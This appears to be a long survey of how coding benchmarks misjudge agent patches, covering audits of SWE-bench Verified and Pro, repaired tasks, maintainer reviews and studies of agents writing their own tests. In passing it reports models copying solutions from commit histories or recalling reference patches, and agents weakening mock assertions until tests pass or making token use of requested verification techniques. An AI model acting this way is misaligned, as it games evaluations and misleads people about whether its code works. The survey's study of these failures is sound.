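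Yao and colleagues compared the cheaper version with the full audit on DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon. It cost 84.6% less and refuted 72.4% of the trials that the full audit had refuted. But only 49.2% of the trials it refuted were ones that the full audit had refuted too. Those percentages imply these counts:

| | Full audit refuted | Full audit did not refute |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper version refuted | 916 | 947 |
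| Cheaper version did not refute | 349 | 719 |

The 72.4% match is less impressive given that the cheaper version also refuted 57% of the trials that the full audit did not refute. Refuting the same number of trials at random would have matched about 64% of the full audit's refutations.

Sharing tests is sound in principle, since a patch that fails a fair test of a requirement violates that requirement, whichever patch prompted the test. So either the full audit missed faults in many of the 947 trials, or many of the shared tests were unfair. Yao and colleagues mainly blame unclear descriptions, which their rule identified in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks. But at an average of about 25 accepted trials per task, those 29 tasks would contain about 730 trials, too few to explain all of the roughly 920 DeepSWE trials that only the cheaper version refuted. Unless those tasks had unusually many accepted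 trials, the full audit probably missed some real faults too.

### Comparison with SWE-ABS

Yao and colleagues also ran SWE-ABS on the same trials with the same model. SWE-ABS strengthens a task's tests before seeing any agent's patch. It refuted 248 trials, while TestJack's cheaper version refuted 1,863. SWE-ABS found 9.9% of the trials that the full audit had refuted, and the full audit confirmed 50.4% of SWE-ABS's refutations.

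The cheaper version found 7.3 times as many of the full audit's refutations as SWE-ABS did, but it also refuted 7.5 times as many trials overall. The full audit agreed with about half of each method's refutations, so this comparison does not show that TestJack's verdicts are more accurate. Seeing the patches did greatly increase the number of failures found. TestJack's tests written in advance refuted only 345 trials, not many more than SWE-ABS. With up to three audits per task added, the number rose to 1,863.

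On SWE-bench Verified, the order seems to be reversed. The full audit refuted 7.6% of accepted trials there, while Yu and colleagues rejected 19.78% of accepted patches with SWE-ABS. The two studies differ in at least three ways:

- **Agents:** SWE-ABS judged patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents at the end of 2025. TestJack judged patches from one newer model, GPT-5.6-sol, which attempted each task twice.
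- **Oracles:** SWE-ABS takes its expected results from the reference patch, though it tries to remove incidental details. TestJack's reviewer must find a basis for each test in the task description or the project's established behaviour. It might therefore reject SWE-ABS's test of a numeric password in Django.
- **Rules:** SWE-ABS runs one strengthened suite on every patch for a task, so a single test can reject many patches. The full audit looks for faults in each patch separately, with at most three rounds of writing and checking tests, and then reviews each test.

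The studies did not run both methods on the same SWE-bench Verified patches, so it is unknown how much each difference matters. The 7.6% doesn't show that SWE-ABS's figure is too high, and neither figure is a general rate at which the benchmark accepts incorrect patches.

### How reliable are the verdicts?

TestJack needs a reference patch that meets every requirement. If the reference patch has a fault, a fair test for that fault fails on the patch, and TestJack discards the test. TestJack can then miss the same fault in the agent's patch. Ordinary development usually has no reference patch. Wu and colleagues suggest using explicit specifications, tests based on the requirements, checks that existing behaviour still works, or review by maintainers.

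TestJack also audits only patches that the official tests accepted, so it can lower a score but never raise it. The overall score of 33.2% could be too low, because some of the refutations may be mistaken and the official tests may have rejected correct patches. It could also be too high, because TestJack may have missed faults in the patches it audited.

Many verdicts also depend on the reviewer's judgement. PatchDiff could not classify two thirds of the patches it inspected, whereas TestJack's reviewer makes such decisions automatically. None of the four experiments compares its verdicts with people's. SWE-ABS checked its labels and tests by hand, and a similar check would help here, especially since the cheaper version and SWE-ABS were both scored against TestJack's own full audit.

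A task from the book catalogue Open Library shows how difficult these judgements can be. The agent had to move readers' notes from one book record to another without deleting any, and report how many moves failed because of a conflict. Its patch always reports one, which matches the single conflict in the official test but is wrong when there are two. The patch also cancels the whole operation if any note conflicts, even though other notes could still move. Yao and colleagues concede that the task description could be read as allowing this cancellation, but they consider the patch wrong because the code keeps a helper function that deletes conflicting notes.

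### Scores as ranges

A patch may still be wrong even if a careful search finds no faults in it. Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, proposes reporting the range of scores that are possible given the undecided patches. A leaderboard that counts every unrefuted patch as solved shows the top of this range, so further valid tests can lower the score but cannot raise it.

The three agents in the PatchDiff study scored 58.5% on average. Extrapolating from the 77 inspected patches lowers this to 52.0% if all the undecided patches are correct and 40.5% if they are all wrong. Both figures still assume that the 594 patches that neither PatchDiff nor the wider tests flagged are correct.

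Nafis applies the same idea to comparisons. Suppose techniques A and B each submit one patch for each of four bugs:

| Bug | A's patch | B's patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Wrong |
| 2 | Same as B's | Same as A's |
| 3 | Undecided | Wrong |
| 4 | Wrong | Undecided |

Let *a* be 1 if A's undecided patch is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and define *b* the same way for B's. A's lead is then (1 + *a* − *b*)/4, which is 0, 25 or 50 percentage points. The comparison is open because a tie is possible. If a new test shows that B's undecided patch is wrong, A leads by 25 or 50 points and the comparison is decided. If the test instead shows that A's patch is wrong, the lead is 0 or 25 points and the comparison stays open.

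Without bug 1, no amount of testing could decide the comparison. Tests can prove the undecided patches wrong but not correct, and proving both wrong would leave a tie. A could win only with evidence that its patch is correct and B's is wrong.

The PatchDiff study doesn't settle which of two real agents, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, is better. LearnByInteract scored 60.2% and OpenHands 53.0%. But if each patch that PatchDiff flagged could be right or wrong, and all the others are correct, LearnByInteract could be anywhere from 21.6 points ahead to 12.2 points behind. Inspecting the flagged patches would narrow this range.

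Nafis tested the method on archived repairs of Java bugs, not on agent leaderboards. The archive's existing verdicts were enough to settle 12 of 16 comparisons between ways of choosing a patch, and further evidence settled the other four. One comparison was still unresolved after 34.7 hours of computing time on tests, because refuting every undecided patch would have produced a tie. Rerunning patches that were essentially copies of the developer's fix took 0.8 hours and settled it by showing that the archive had wrongly recorded some of them as failing.

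A match with the developer's fix can also confirm that some agents' patches are correct. In a subset of 133 patches from the PatchDiff study, 15 were identical to the developer's fix. Most of the others would need other evidence of correctness, such as a review by someone who understands the requirement.

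## What engineers find when they inspect the tests and the passing patches

Generated tests can show that a patch behaves differently from the reference patch, but someone still has to judge whether a test is fair and whether a passing patch is good enough to use. In 2025 and 2026, several organisations asked experienced engineers to judge both. Most of the audits began with tasks that agents had failed, so they found far more cases of tests rejecting correct patches than of tests accepting incorrect ones. Maintainers who read passing patches found many that they would not have merged.

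### The tasks a strong model kept failing

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because many tasks in the original SWE-bench were unfair. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the company kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

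The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these tasks, or 82 of the 138:

- In 49 tasks, the tests required details of one particular implementation.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked functionality that the description did not mention.
- The other 7 tasks had miscellaneous problems.

One task was to make the diagram tool in Pylint, a Python code checker, read type hints. The reference patch adds a helper function, `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name, so a patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any test runs. In another task, the developer's pull request fixed three separate problems in a SymPy function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The tests cover all three, so a patch that fixes only the one in the task description fails.

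The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. The engineers did not inspect the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. The tests for those tasks accept some patches but may reject other correct ones, so the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark is probably higher than 16.4% by the same standard.

An audit that starts from the tasks agents failed finds a higher share of flawed tasks as models improve. Suppose that 80 of 500 tasks have tests that no agent can pass without guessing. An agent that solves 40% of the other 420 tasks fails 332, and 24% of those are flawed. An agent that solves 95% of the 420 fails 101, and 79% of those are flawed. The same 80 flawed tasks hardly affect the first agent's score but account for most of the second agent's failures.

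Unfair tests can also reward an agent for having memorized the reference patch. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, a Django task, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce parts of some reference patches or task descriptions from memory. The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

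### Four kinds of defect in SWE-bench Pro

That recommendation lasted about five months. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes the process:

1. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts at each task, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.
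2. Agents with access to the repositories investigated each flagged task several times. They ran tests and checked whether nearby code resolved an apparent ambiguity. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731).
3. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed a view from the description, the tests and the reference patch before they consulted the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken (34.1%).

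OpenAI's summary figure of about 30% is between the two counts. Neither count includes any broken tasks among the 445 that the filter did not flag. But the engineers saw only flagged tasks, which may have made them more likely to find fault.

The audit sorted the defects into four types, which lead to different errors:

| Defect | What is wrong | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | They require implementation details that the task does not specify | False rejection |
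| Underspecified task | It omits a requirement that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer | False rejection |
| Misleading task | It points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | False rejection |
| Low-coverage tests | They check too little of the requested feature | False acceptance |

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

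### Names the task never states

Held-out tests are meant to contain some surprises for the agent. *Relic* (2026) distinguishes hidden test cases, which are fair, from hidden requirements, which are not. If a task asks for a program that reads any valid JSON or CSV file, the tests may use files the agent has never seen, but they should not require the program to read YAML as well.

Names such as `get_annotation` are a common kind of hidden requirement, especially when the task is to add a feature, because the new names are not yet in the repository. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) measures the effect of disclosing them. The researchers compared the reference patch with the new tests to find names that the patch defines and the tests use. An agent can choose any other new name without affecting the result. Among 131 SWE-bench Pro tasks whose reference patches introduced new names,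 about half had tests that depended on at least one of those names.

They then gave three models different amounts of information about these names in 68 tasks. A "declaration" contains the name, whether it is a function, class, variable or file, where it belongs, and how to call it if it is a function. The last column adds a description of what the code should do, which another model wrote after reading the reference patch. The figures are numbers of tasks solved:

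| Model | No hints | Names only | Declarations | Declarations and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 38 | 37 | 50 | 39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7 | 15 | 20 | 19 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 16 |

Giving GPT 5.6 Luna the declarations raised its success rate from 55.9% to 73.5%. Giving it only the names did not help, perhaps because the tests also depend on which file a function is in and what arguments it takes.

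The size of this effect is uncertain. Each model attempted each task once, and GPT 5.6 Luna solved 11 fewer tasks when it received descriptions as well as declarations. Extra information should not make tasks that much harder, so chance may explain much of both changes. The gains were also much smaller on FEA-Bench, another benchmark of new features, where declarations raised the same model's result from 33 to 35 of 44 tasks. Besides removing guesswork, a declaration shows the agent how the developer divided up the work.

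A missing name is sometimes the agent's fault rather than the task's. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents add features to a project in stages, and the held-out tests sometimes would not compile against their code. When the code lacked a name that the tests needed, the current stage's specification contained that name in 44.1% of cases, and an earlier stage's did in another 30.5%. So in roughly three quarters of these cases, the agent had failed to follow a stated requirement, and the tests were right to fail its code. An auditor who sees an import error has to check the task description before calling the test unfair.

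### Repairing the tasks

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the benchmark instead of abandoning it. The team came from Scale AI, which created SWE-bench Pro, and Reflection AI. In the last of three rounds of repair, agents flagged 200 of the 731 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours deciding whether each complaint was justified. They dismissed the complaints about 45 tasks, most often complaints that the instructions gave away part of the solution.

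The engineers' one rule was that the instructions must state any behaviour that the reference patch adds and a held-out test checks, but not how the patch implements it. They changed instructions and left the tests alone, because loosening a test changes what the benchmark measures. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, then solved the task from the new instructions. The team kept the change only if that solution passed.

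One such task was to list the applications installed on a Mac. The instructions said to use the name of an application's folder when the program could not read the application's name, and two agents reported `Sample.app`. The test expected `Sample`, because the reference patch removes the `.app` ending. The repaired instructions said to remove it.

Over all three rounds and a final review, the team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which together make up 66% of the benchmark. That figure counts every task that needed a specific change, however small, so it is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%. For 247 of the 480 tasks, the main defect was in the grading software or its environment. Some test scripts, for example, ran out of memory running a whole repository's tests. In another 141 tasks, the tests required something the instructions left out.

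On the remaining 642 tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, failing four. Scores near 80% on the original benchmark had therefore reflected its defects as well as the limits of the models. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the defects, because the team removed 89 tasks and the repaired instructions give agents more help than a typical bug report would. A set of 27 tasks with repaired instructions provides clearer evidence. Of these, 18 had not been solved by any agent setup tested on the original versions, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of the 18.

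Benchmark makers can also look for unfair tests before release. For *SWE-sweep*, a language model checked whether any reasonable fix would pass each bug's tests. Four people then reviewed 50 bugs from the finished benchmark. At least three of them considered the tests fair for every bug, and all four did for 47. But reading a task does not reveal every hidden requirement. Dan and colleagues had one agent compare instructions, tests and reference patches without running anything, and separately examined why strong agents had failed. The second method flagged 39 tasks that the first had missed, because some defects appeared only when an agent wrote a reasonable solution and the tests rejected it.

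### Why inspection finds few weak tests

OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-bench Pro disagreed most about low coverage. The agent-assisted review found it in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks (about 30). In the engineers' review, it was the most common label for 9.4% of tasks (about 69). Dan and colleagues later put 34 tasks in a similar category. Re-testing gave much less favourable results. In 97 of the 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks they examined, Yu and colleagues found a patch that had passed the original tests but failed their strengthened ones. Yao and colleagues refuted 29.2% of one model's accepted trials.

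Part of the gap comes from how auditors choose tasks. OpenAI chose them partly from records of failed attempts, which help auditors find tests that reject correct patches. Like the catalogues of failures, these records leave out wrong patches that the tests accepted, so a task with weak tests can look easy.

Engineers also miss weaknesses in tests because it is hard to imagine a mistake they haven't seen. They can spot a large gap, such as the one in a Flipt task that required the agent to add a caching layer. The tests cover only error cases, so functions that never store or return anything pass. But the weakness of Django's test with the password `'secret'` becomes obvious only next to a patch that mishandles a numeric password.

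The two kinds of study also count tasks differently. The engineers' 9.4% leaves out tasks where weak tests were a secondary problem, because each task is counted only under its most common label. Yu and colleagues count a task if even one of many patches that passed the original tests fails the new ones, and some of the new tests may demand more than the issue does. Even so, the difference in results is large enough that inspection almost certainly undercounts weak tests.

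This affects the repaired benchmark too. Dan and colleagues' engineers wrote almost no new tests. When they noticed weak tests, they discarded the task in all but one case. The 99.4% score therefore means the tests now reject very few of Claude Opus 5's patches, but it doesn't measure how many of the accepted patches are wrong.

### Would maintainers merge the passing patches?

A direct way to look for false acceptances is to have a project's maintainers read patches that passed the tests. In a review published in March 2026, four active maintainers read 296 agent patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. Two of the maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on pytest. Their projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

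The maintainers reviewed each patch like an ordinary pull request, accepting it or asking for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. Maintainers differ in their standards, so the organisers also gave them 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted 68% of these.

The organisers treated that 68% as the best result an agent could expect, and divided each model's score from the maintainers by it. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, for example, its adjusted score is 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores, and about half of the passing patches were not good enough to merge. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

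The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good patch from an agent as one from a person. They may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects, and this would have raised the human acceptance rate and exaggerated the adjusted gap. The organisers asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the review easier for the agents. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, but only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the project's standards can't be separated from that person's.

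The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting passing patches:

- **Core functionality:** the patch did not properly solve the problem in the issue.
- **Damage to other code:** the patch solved the problem but broke something else.
- **Code quality:** the patch was too long, for example, or ignored the project's conventions.

Better functional tests could catch only the first two, and a project may reasonably refuse a patch that works on every input. The 24 points are therefore not an estimate of false acceptances, and they are not comparable with re-testing results such as those of *SWE-Proof*.

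The mix of these reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found faults in core functionality in more of its passing patches, so some of the rise in its test score came from wrong solutions. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its rejected patches had passed the tests and fallen short only on quality. GPT-5 wrote lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

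All the agents date from mid-2024 to September 2025, so the results may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the evidence for a widening gap is weak. The difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when the organisers included only models that were the best available when released.

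The organisers also warn against reading the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent submitted one patch and got no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after the maintainer's comments. Many of the quality problems might disappear with better instructions or one round of review. The maintainers reviewed the patches without the automated checks that normally run on a pull request, though they knew the patches had passed a set of tests.

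### How often do tests reject correct patches?

The organisers of the maintainer review had to decide what to do with patches that failed the tests. They counted them all as unacceptable, on the ground that SWE-bench Verified rarely rejects valid work. To check this, the maintainers read 31 failed patches for 27 tasks and found a wrongly rejected patch in only one task. That seems to contradict OpenAI's 59.4%, and Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025 that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed. The three figures come from different samples:

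| Review | What people examined | What they found | Share of all 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently | 82 flawed tasks | At least 16.4% |
| Brand and Denain | 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents solved | 14 flawed tasks | 5% to 10%, by extrapolation |
| Maintainer review | Failed patches for 27 tasks | 1 task with a wrongly rejected patch | No estimate |

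Brand and Denain found flaws in 35% of the tasks they inspected. If that rate holds for all the tasks that no agent had solved, the flawed ones make up about 6% of the benchmark. Including tasks that only one or two of the five agents had solved raises the figure to 10%. Brand and Denain deliberately set a low bar for calling a task flawed. For example, they counted a task whose issue mentioned a failure with negative hours because its tests also covered negative minutes.

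OpenAI's 82 tasks exceed even Brand and Denain's upper estimate, so part of this disagreement is real. Brand and Denain's sample was small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 35% and 59.4%. The difference is more likely due to the effort spent reviewing each task. OpenAI had six or more engineers read each one, so there was a better chance that someone would notice a name or behaviour missing from the description. A second team then confirmed their findings, which makes OpenAI's count more convincing, though its engineers may also have been readier to call a requirement unfair.

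The maintainers' result is compatible with either estimate. The 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, so they were not a random sample. Even if they had been, one case in 27 would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.1% to 19%.

The maintainers also judged the patches, not whether the tests were fair. An unfair test may not have rejected any good patches, because many failed patches are simply wrong. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch, so a patch that worked but was badly written counted as rightly rejected when it failed the tests. This standard was strict enough that they turned down about a third of the human patches, so it probably hid some false rejections.

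Wu and colleagues make the same distinction between tasks and patches when they discuss the 53 tasks for which SWE-ABS's new tests were too strict. The share of tasks with unfair tests differs from the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Suppose an agent writes a working patch for each of 100 tasks, 16 of which have unfair tests. If half of those 16 patches use the expected name or wording, the tests reject 8% of the agent's correct patches. They would reject fewer from an agent that had memorized the developer's fixes and more from one that solved problems in unusual ways. To measure the rate directly, engineers would have to judge a random sample of one agent's failed patches on function alone, without knowing which tests they had failed.

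## Experiments on whether agents can test their own work

Benchmarks grade an agent with tests that someone else wrote. In everyday use, an agent often has only its own tests, and it submits its work when they pass. An agent that misreads a task may write the same misreading into its tests. The agent that decided NodeBB's reserved tags should match exactly could easily have written a test to check that an ordinary user can create the tag `LOCKED`. That test would have passed and made the patch look more trustworthy.

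An agent's tests can also miss a mistake because they never try the input that exposes it. Experiments in 2026 found many cases of both this failure and wrong expected results. Which one is more common matters because better test design can supply the missing inputs, but correcting expected results requires a second source of correct answers.

### Tests written with the faulty code in view

In *On the risk of coding before testing* (July 2026), Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis measured how seeing a faulty program affects the tests a model then writes. They had five models write ten solutions to each problem in three collections of Python tasks, and kept the solutions that ran but gave wrong output. They dropped any fault that more than half of the reference tests caught. If a task still had several faulty solutions, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests.

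The models then wrote tests for these programs. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one. When the conversation already contained the coding request and the faulty program, the tests detected about 14% of the faults. When the model started a new conversation with only the task description, the tests detected 25%. The gap ranged from 7.9 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 17.7 for GPT-4.1 mini and was statistically significant for all five models.

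A related comparison suggests that models shown the code mostly test what it does rather than what the task requires. Adding the faulty code to the description lowered detection by an average of 13.2 points. Removing the description, so that the model saw only the code, lowered it by just 1.9 points more.

The wrong expected results seem to cause tests to miss more faults than the choice of inputs does. Tests written from the description alone often tried fewer inputs on which the faulty and correct programs differ, yet they detected more faults. In the `last_n` example, a model that reads `xs[-n:]` may well test *n* = 0, work out that the code returns the whole list, and record that as the correct answer.

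Konstantinou and colleagues asked the models to summarise the code first, to reason step by step, or to check their tests by answering follow-up questions. With each method, the models' tests detected fewer faults than with the description alone. With follow-up questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374, but they detected fewer faults. Line coverage was around 97% in both cases, so it did not reflect this difference.

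The absolute rates are low partly because the researchers chose faults that are hard to catch. The tasks were small and the models were not the strongest available, so the 11-point gap may not hold for a current agent in a large repository. The team also did not penalise suites for additional tests that wrongly fail the correct program. Still, the result supports the easiest precaution, which is to have the tests written from the requirement in a conversation that does not contain the code.

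### Tests written from a specification

Even that precaution left three quarters of the faults undetected. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) examined more closely what agents can do with only a specification. Someone rebuilding a familiar kind of program, such as a C compiler, can often reuse an existing test suite, but new software starts with only a description of what it should do.

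The benchmark, published in October, contains 165 command-line applications written in Rust, Go, C or C++. Each has a specification (median length about 5,600 words), a working program and a large reference test suite. An agent reads the specification and writes a complete test suite without seeing the program. Its result is the suite's mutation score, excluding any test that fails on the working program.

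Ordinary mutants would be a poor measure here, because a random edit might break half the program or violate nothing in the specification. The team therefore tied each mutant to one requirement:

1. They linked each section of the specification to the reference tests that check it, and chose six of those tests.
2. For each chosen test, a coding agent changed the program's logic so that it violated the behaviour the test checks.
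3. They ran the reference tests on the six mutants. They kept three, preferring those that the chosen test caught and few other tests did, and an agent narrowed the faults further where needed.
4. They discarded a mutant if its chosen test missed it or if more than 20% of the unrelated tests caught it.

This left an average of 74 mutants per application, 73% of which are caught by exactly one reference test. Agents could produce artificial faults. One early mutant of a tool that manages domain names failed only when given the three exact names in the reference test. The instructions therefore told agents to change the underlying rule, and the replacement mutant drops all but the first of three domains, whatever their names.

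The last column of this table gives the results when the same models wrote programs from the same specifications:

| Model | Mutants caught | Tests that pass on the correct program | Reference tests passed by the model's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
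| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

On average, the models' programs passed 82% of the reference tests, but every model's tests caught less than 60% of the mutants. Misunderstanding what the program should do explains little of the stronger models' failure to catch mutants, since about 95% of their tests expect the right result. When Egashira and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the working program, so that it could look up the right result for any test, the share of valid tests rose to 98.4%, but the share of mutants caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

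The agents' test suites checked too little. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contain. In the code-search tool ast-grep, a command accepts several file paths, and one mutant ignores the second. Claude Opus 5 caught this mutant by testing the command with two paths, but GPT-5.6 Sol used only one and missed it. Claude Opus 5's assertions were sometimes too weak. One of its tests requested a script for the Elvish command shell but checked only that the result was long and mentioned certain commands, so a mutant that returned a script for a different shell passed.

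Combining test suites from several models helps only modestly. The suites by Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash together caught 59% of the mutants, compared with 54% for Claude Opus 5 alone, counted the same way.

The gap between 82% and the mutation scores overstates how much worse agents are at testing than at programming. One piece of general logic can satisfy many requirements, whereas a test suite has to check each one separately. The mutants are also unusually hard to catch because the team selected faults that make very few tests fail, and an agent's own mistakes might make many more fail. The reference suites catch every mutant only because the team discarded any that those suites missed, so there is no human score for comparison.

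Real projects may also be harder to test if agents have only the developers' documentation to work from. On 30 applications with extensive developer documentation, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 25.5% of the mutants when it worked from the benchmark's specifications and 4.0% when it worked from that documentation.

### Tests that must also accept correct patches

An agent that repairs existing code may also "fix" a patch that was already correct if its own test is too strict. *SWEPatchTest*, also from October, measures both this and missed mistakes, using an average of 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches per task.

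GPT-5.6-sol's test suites rejected every incorrect patch in 47.7% of tasks and accepted every correct one in 28.6%. They did both, and also distinguished the buggy code from the reference patch, in the 9.2% of tasks mentioned earlier. Claude Fable 5.1's suites met all three conditions in 7.9% of tasks, a difference that could be due to chance.

The balance between accepting incorrect patches and rejecting correct ones depended heavily on the tasks. On issues from SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.6-sol's suites rejected 82.6% of incorrect patches and accepted 79.2% of correct ones. On DeepSWE, whose tasks ask for larger additions, they rejected 96.8% of incorrect patches but accepted only 34.3% of correct ones. A plausible explanation is that larger tasks leave more details open, and tests that require one arbitrary choice fail correct patches that made another. However, the task collections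 also differ in other ways.

The patches came from many models, so these figures do not measure whether an agent's tests are especially likely to miss its own mistakes. These agents wrote their tests without seeing any of the patches being judged, so the figures do show that keeping a faulty patch out of an agent's view is not enough to ensure that its tests catch the fault.

### Tests that run but check too little

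Agents can run their tests and revise them, which should improve the tests. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines what this revision achieves for tests that use mocks. A mock stands in for part of a program that a test can't conveniently use, such as a bank's payment service. A stub tells the mock how to respond, and a mock assertion checks how the program called the mock.

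Suppose a payment function should try a payment up to three times, retrying only if the bank's service times out. A test replaces the service with a mock that times out on the first call and accepts the payment on the second. A correct function then stops, while a faulty one calls the mock a third time. Both versions report success, so the test exposes the fault only if it asserts that the mock was called exactly twice. If it asserted "at least one call", both versions would pass.

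The researchers removed the mocks, stubs and mock assertions from 165 Java and Python test suites and had models restore them. They ran the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone and in three scaffolds, where it could run the tests and try again:

| Result | Model alone | In the three scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| Java test cases that pass | 44.1% | 71.2% to 88.7% |
| Python test cases that pass | 86.5% | 79.2% to 96.0% |
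| Java mock assertions matching the reference | 61.2% | 45.7% to 59.8% |
| Python mock assertions matching the reference | 71.8% | 36.6% to 46.5% |

Letting the agents run tests made many more Java tests pass, but the restored assertions were no more faithful to the originals, and in Python they were much less faithful. The agents also did not consistently catch more mutants in which the program made a wrong call. Extra time raised the pass rate slightly but did not make the mocks more faithful.

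An assertion can differ from the reference and still be reasonable. Some agents also ran out of time before they delivered anything, but time limits can't explain the whole drop. With the mini-SWE-agent scaffold, 96.0% of the Python test cases passed, but the suites contained only 36.6% of the reference mock assertions. Running a test shows an agent whether it passes on the current code, but not whether it would fail on a faulty version, so an agent that revises until everything passes has no particular reason to keep a strict assertion. This fits Xu and Wu's finding that agents often rely on uninformative checks.

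### Asking for a better technique

In *agentic testing* (2026), the software engineer Dan Luu examined whether coding agents do better when told how to test. He had GPT-5.6 Sol, working in OpenAI's scaffold Codex, write a Rust implementation of the compression format Zstd. He compared 26 versions of the prompt. One gave no advice on testing, while others named a technique or tool, such as test-driven development, property-based testing or the proof assistant Lean. Another was "Make no mistakes". He also tried four longer sets of instructions, known as skills. Luu ran each of the 30 conditions 80 times at each of two effort levels, and the score was the share of runs that passed all the hidden tests.

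No instruction did much better than the rest, and the prompt without any advice scored above average. In the logs, agents usually wrote the tests they would have written anyway and added a token use of the named technique, which explains why the instructions made little difference.

- **Formal verification** uses mathematical proof to show that a program has certain properties. With the tool Verus, agents proved facts about simple arithmetic, or statements whose conclusion repeated their assumptions. They did not verify the code they had written.
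- **Property-based testing** generates many inputs and checks a rule that should hold for all of them. With the library QuickCheck, 63 of 160 runs checked only one rule. Most of the random inputs were not valid Zstd data, so the program rejected them before reaching the difficult code.
- **Differential testing** appeared in some form in 135 of 160 runs, but agents never built two complete versions to compare. Where the comparison might have exposed a bug, they tended to write the same bug twice.
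- **Fuzzing** feeds a program random data. Only 10 of 160 runs generated data with a realistic structure, and half of those found real bugs.

With test-driven development, in which a programmer writes a failing test before the code that makes it pass, agents wrote twice as many tests but still scored below average. They had failing tests before doing substantial work on the implementation in 67 of 160 runs, compared with none under the plain prompt, but they rarely worked in the small steps the method prescribes. *TDD inside the agent loop*, an article on Martin Fowler's website, similarly reports that agents often write the code first, skip watching the test fail, or write so much code that the next test passes immediately.

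One of the mistakes that got through was in a Zstd calculation. The correct formula is `byte1 + (byte2 << 8) + 0x7F00`, but many agents wrote `|`, a bitwise "or", instead of the last plus sign. If both bytes are 0, both versions give 32,512. If the second byte is 1 instead, the correct answer is 32,768, but the faulty version still gives 32,512. Agents that used a logic solver proved properties related to this calculation but still wrote the wrong operator.

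Zstd also requires programs to reverse the order of certain bits between compression and decompression. Agents often forgot this and tested with data that reads the same in both directions, which hides the fault just as `[1, 2, 1]` would hide the array bug in TestJack's DeepSWE example. Another weak test used four identical streams of data, so it could not detect whether the program had mixed them up.

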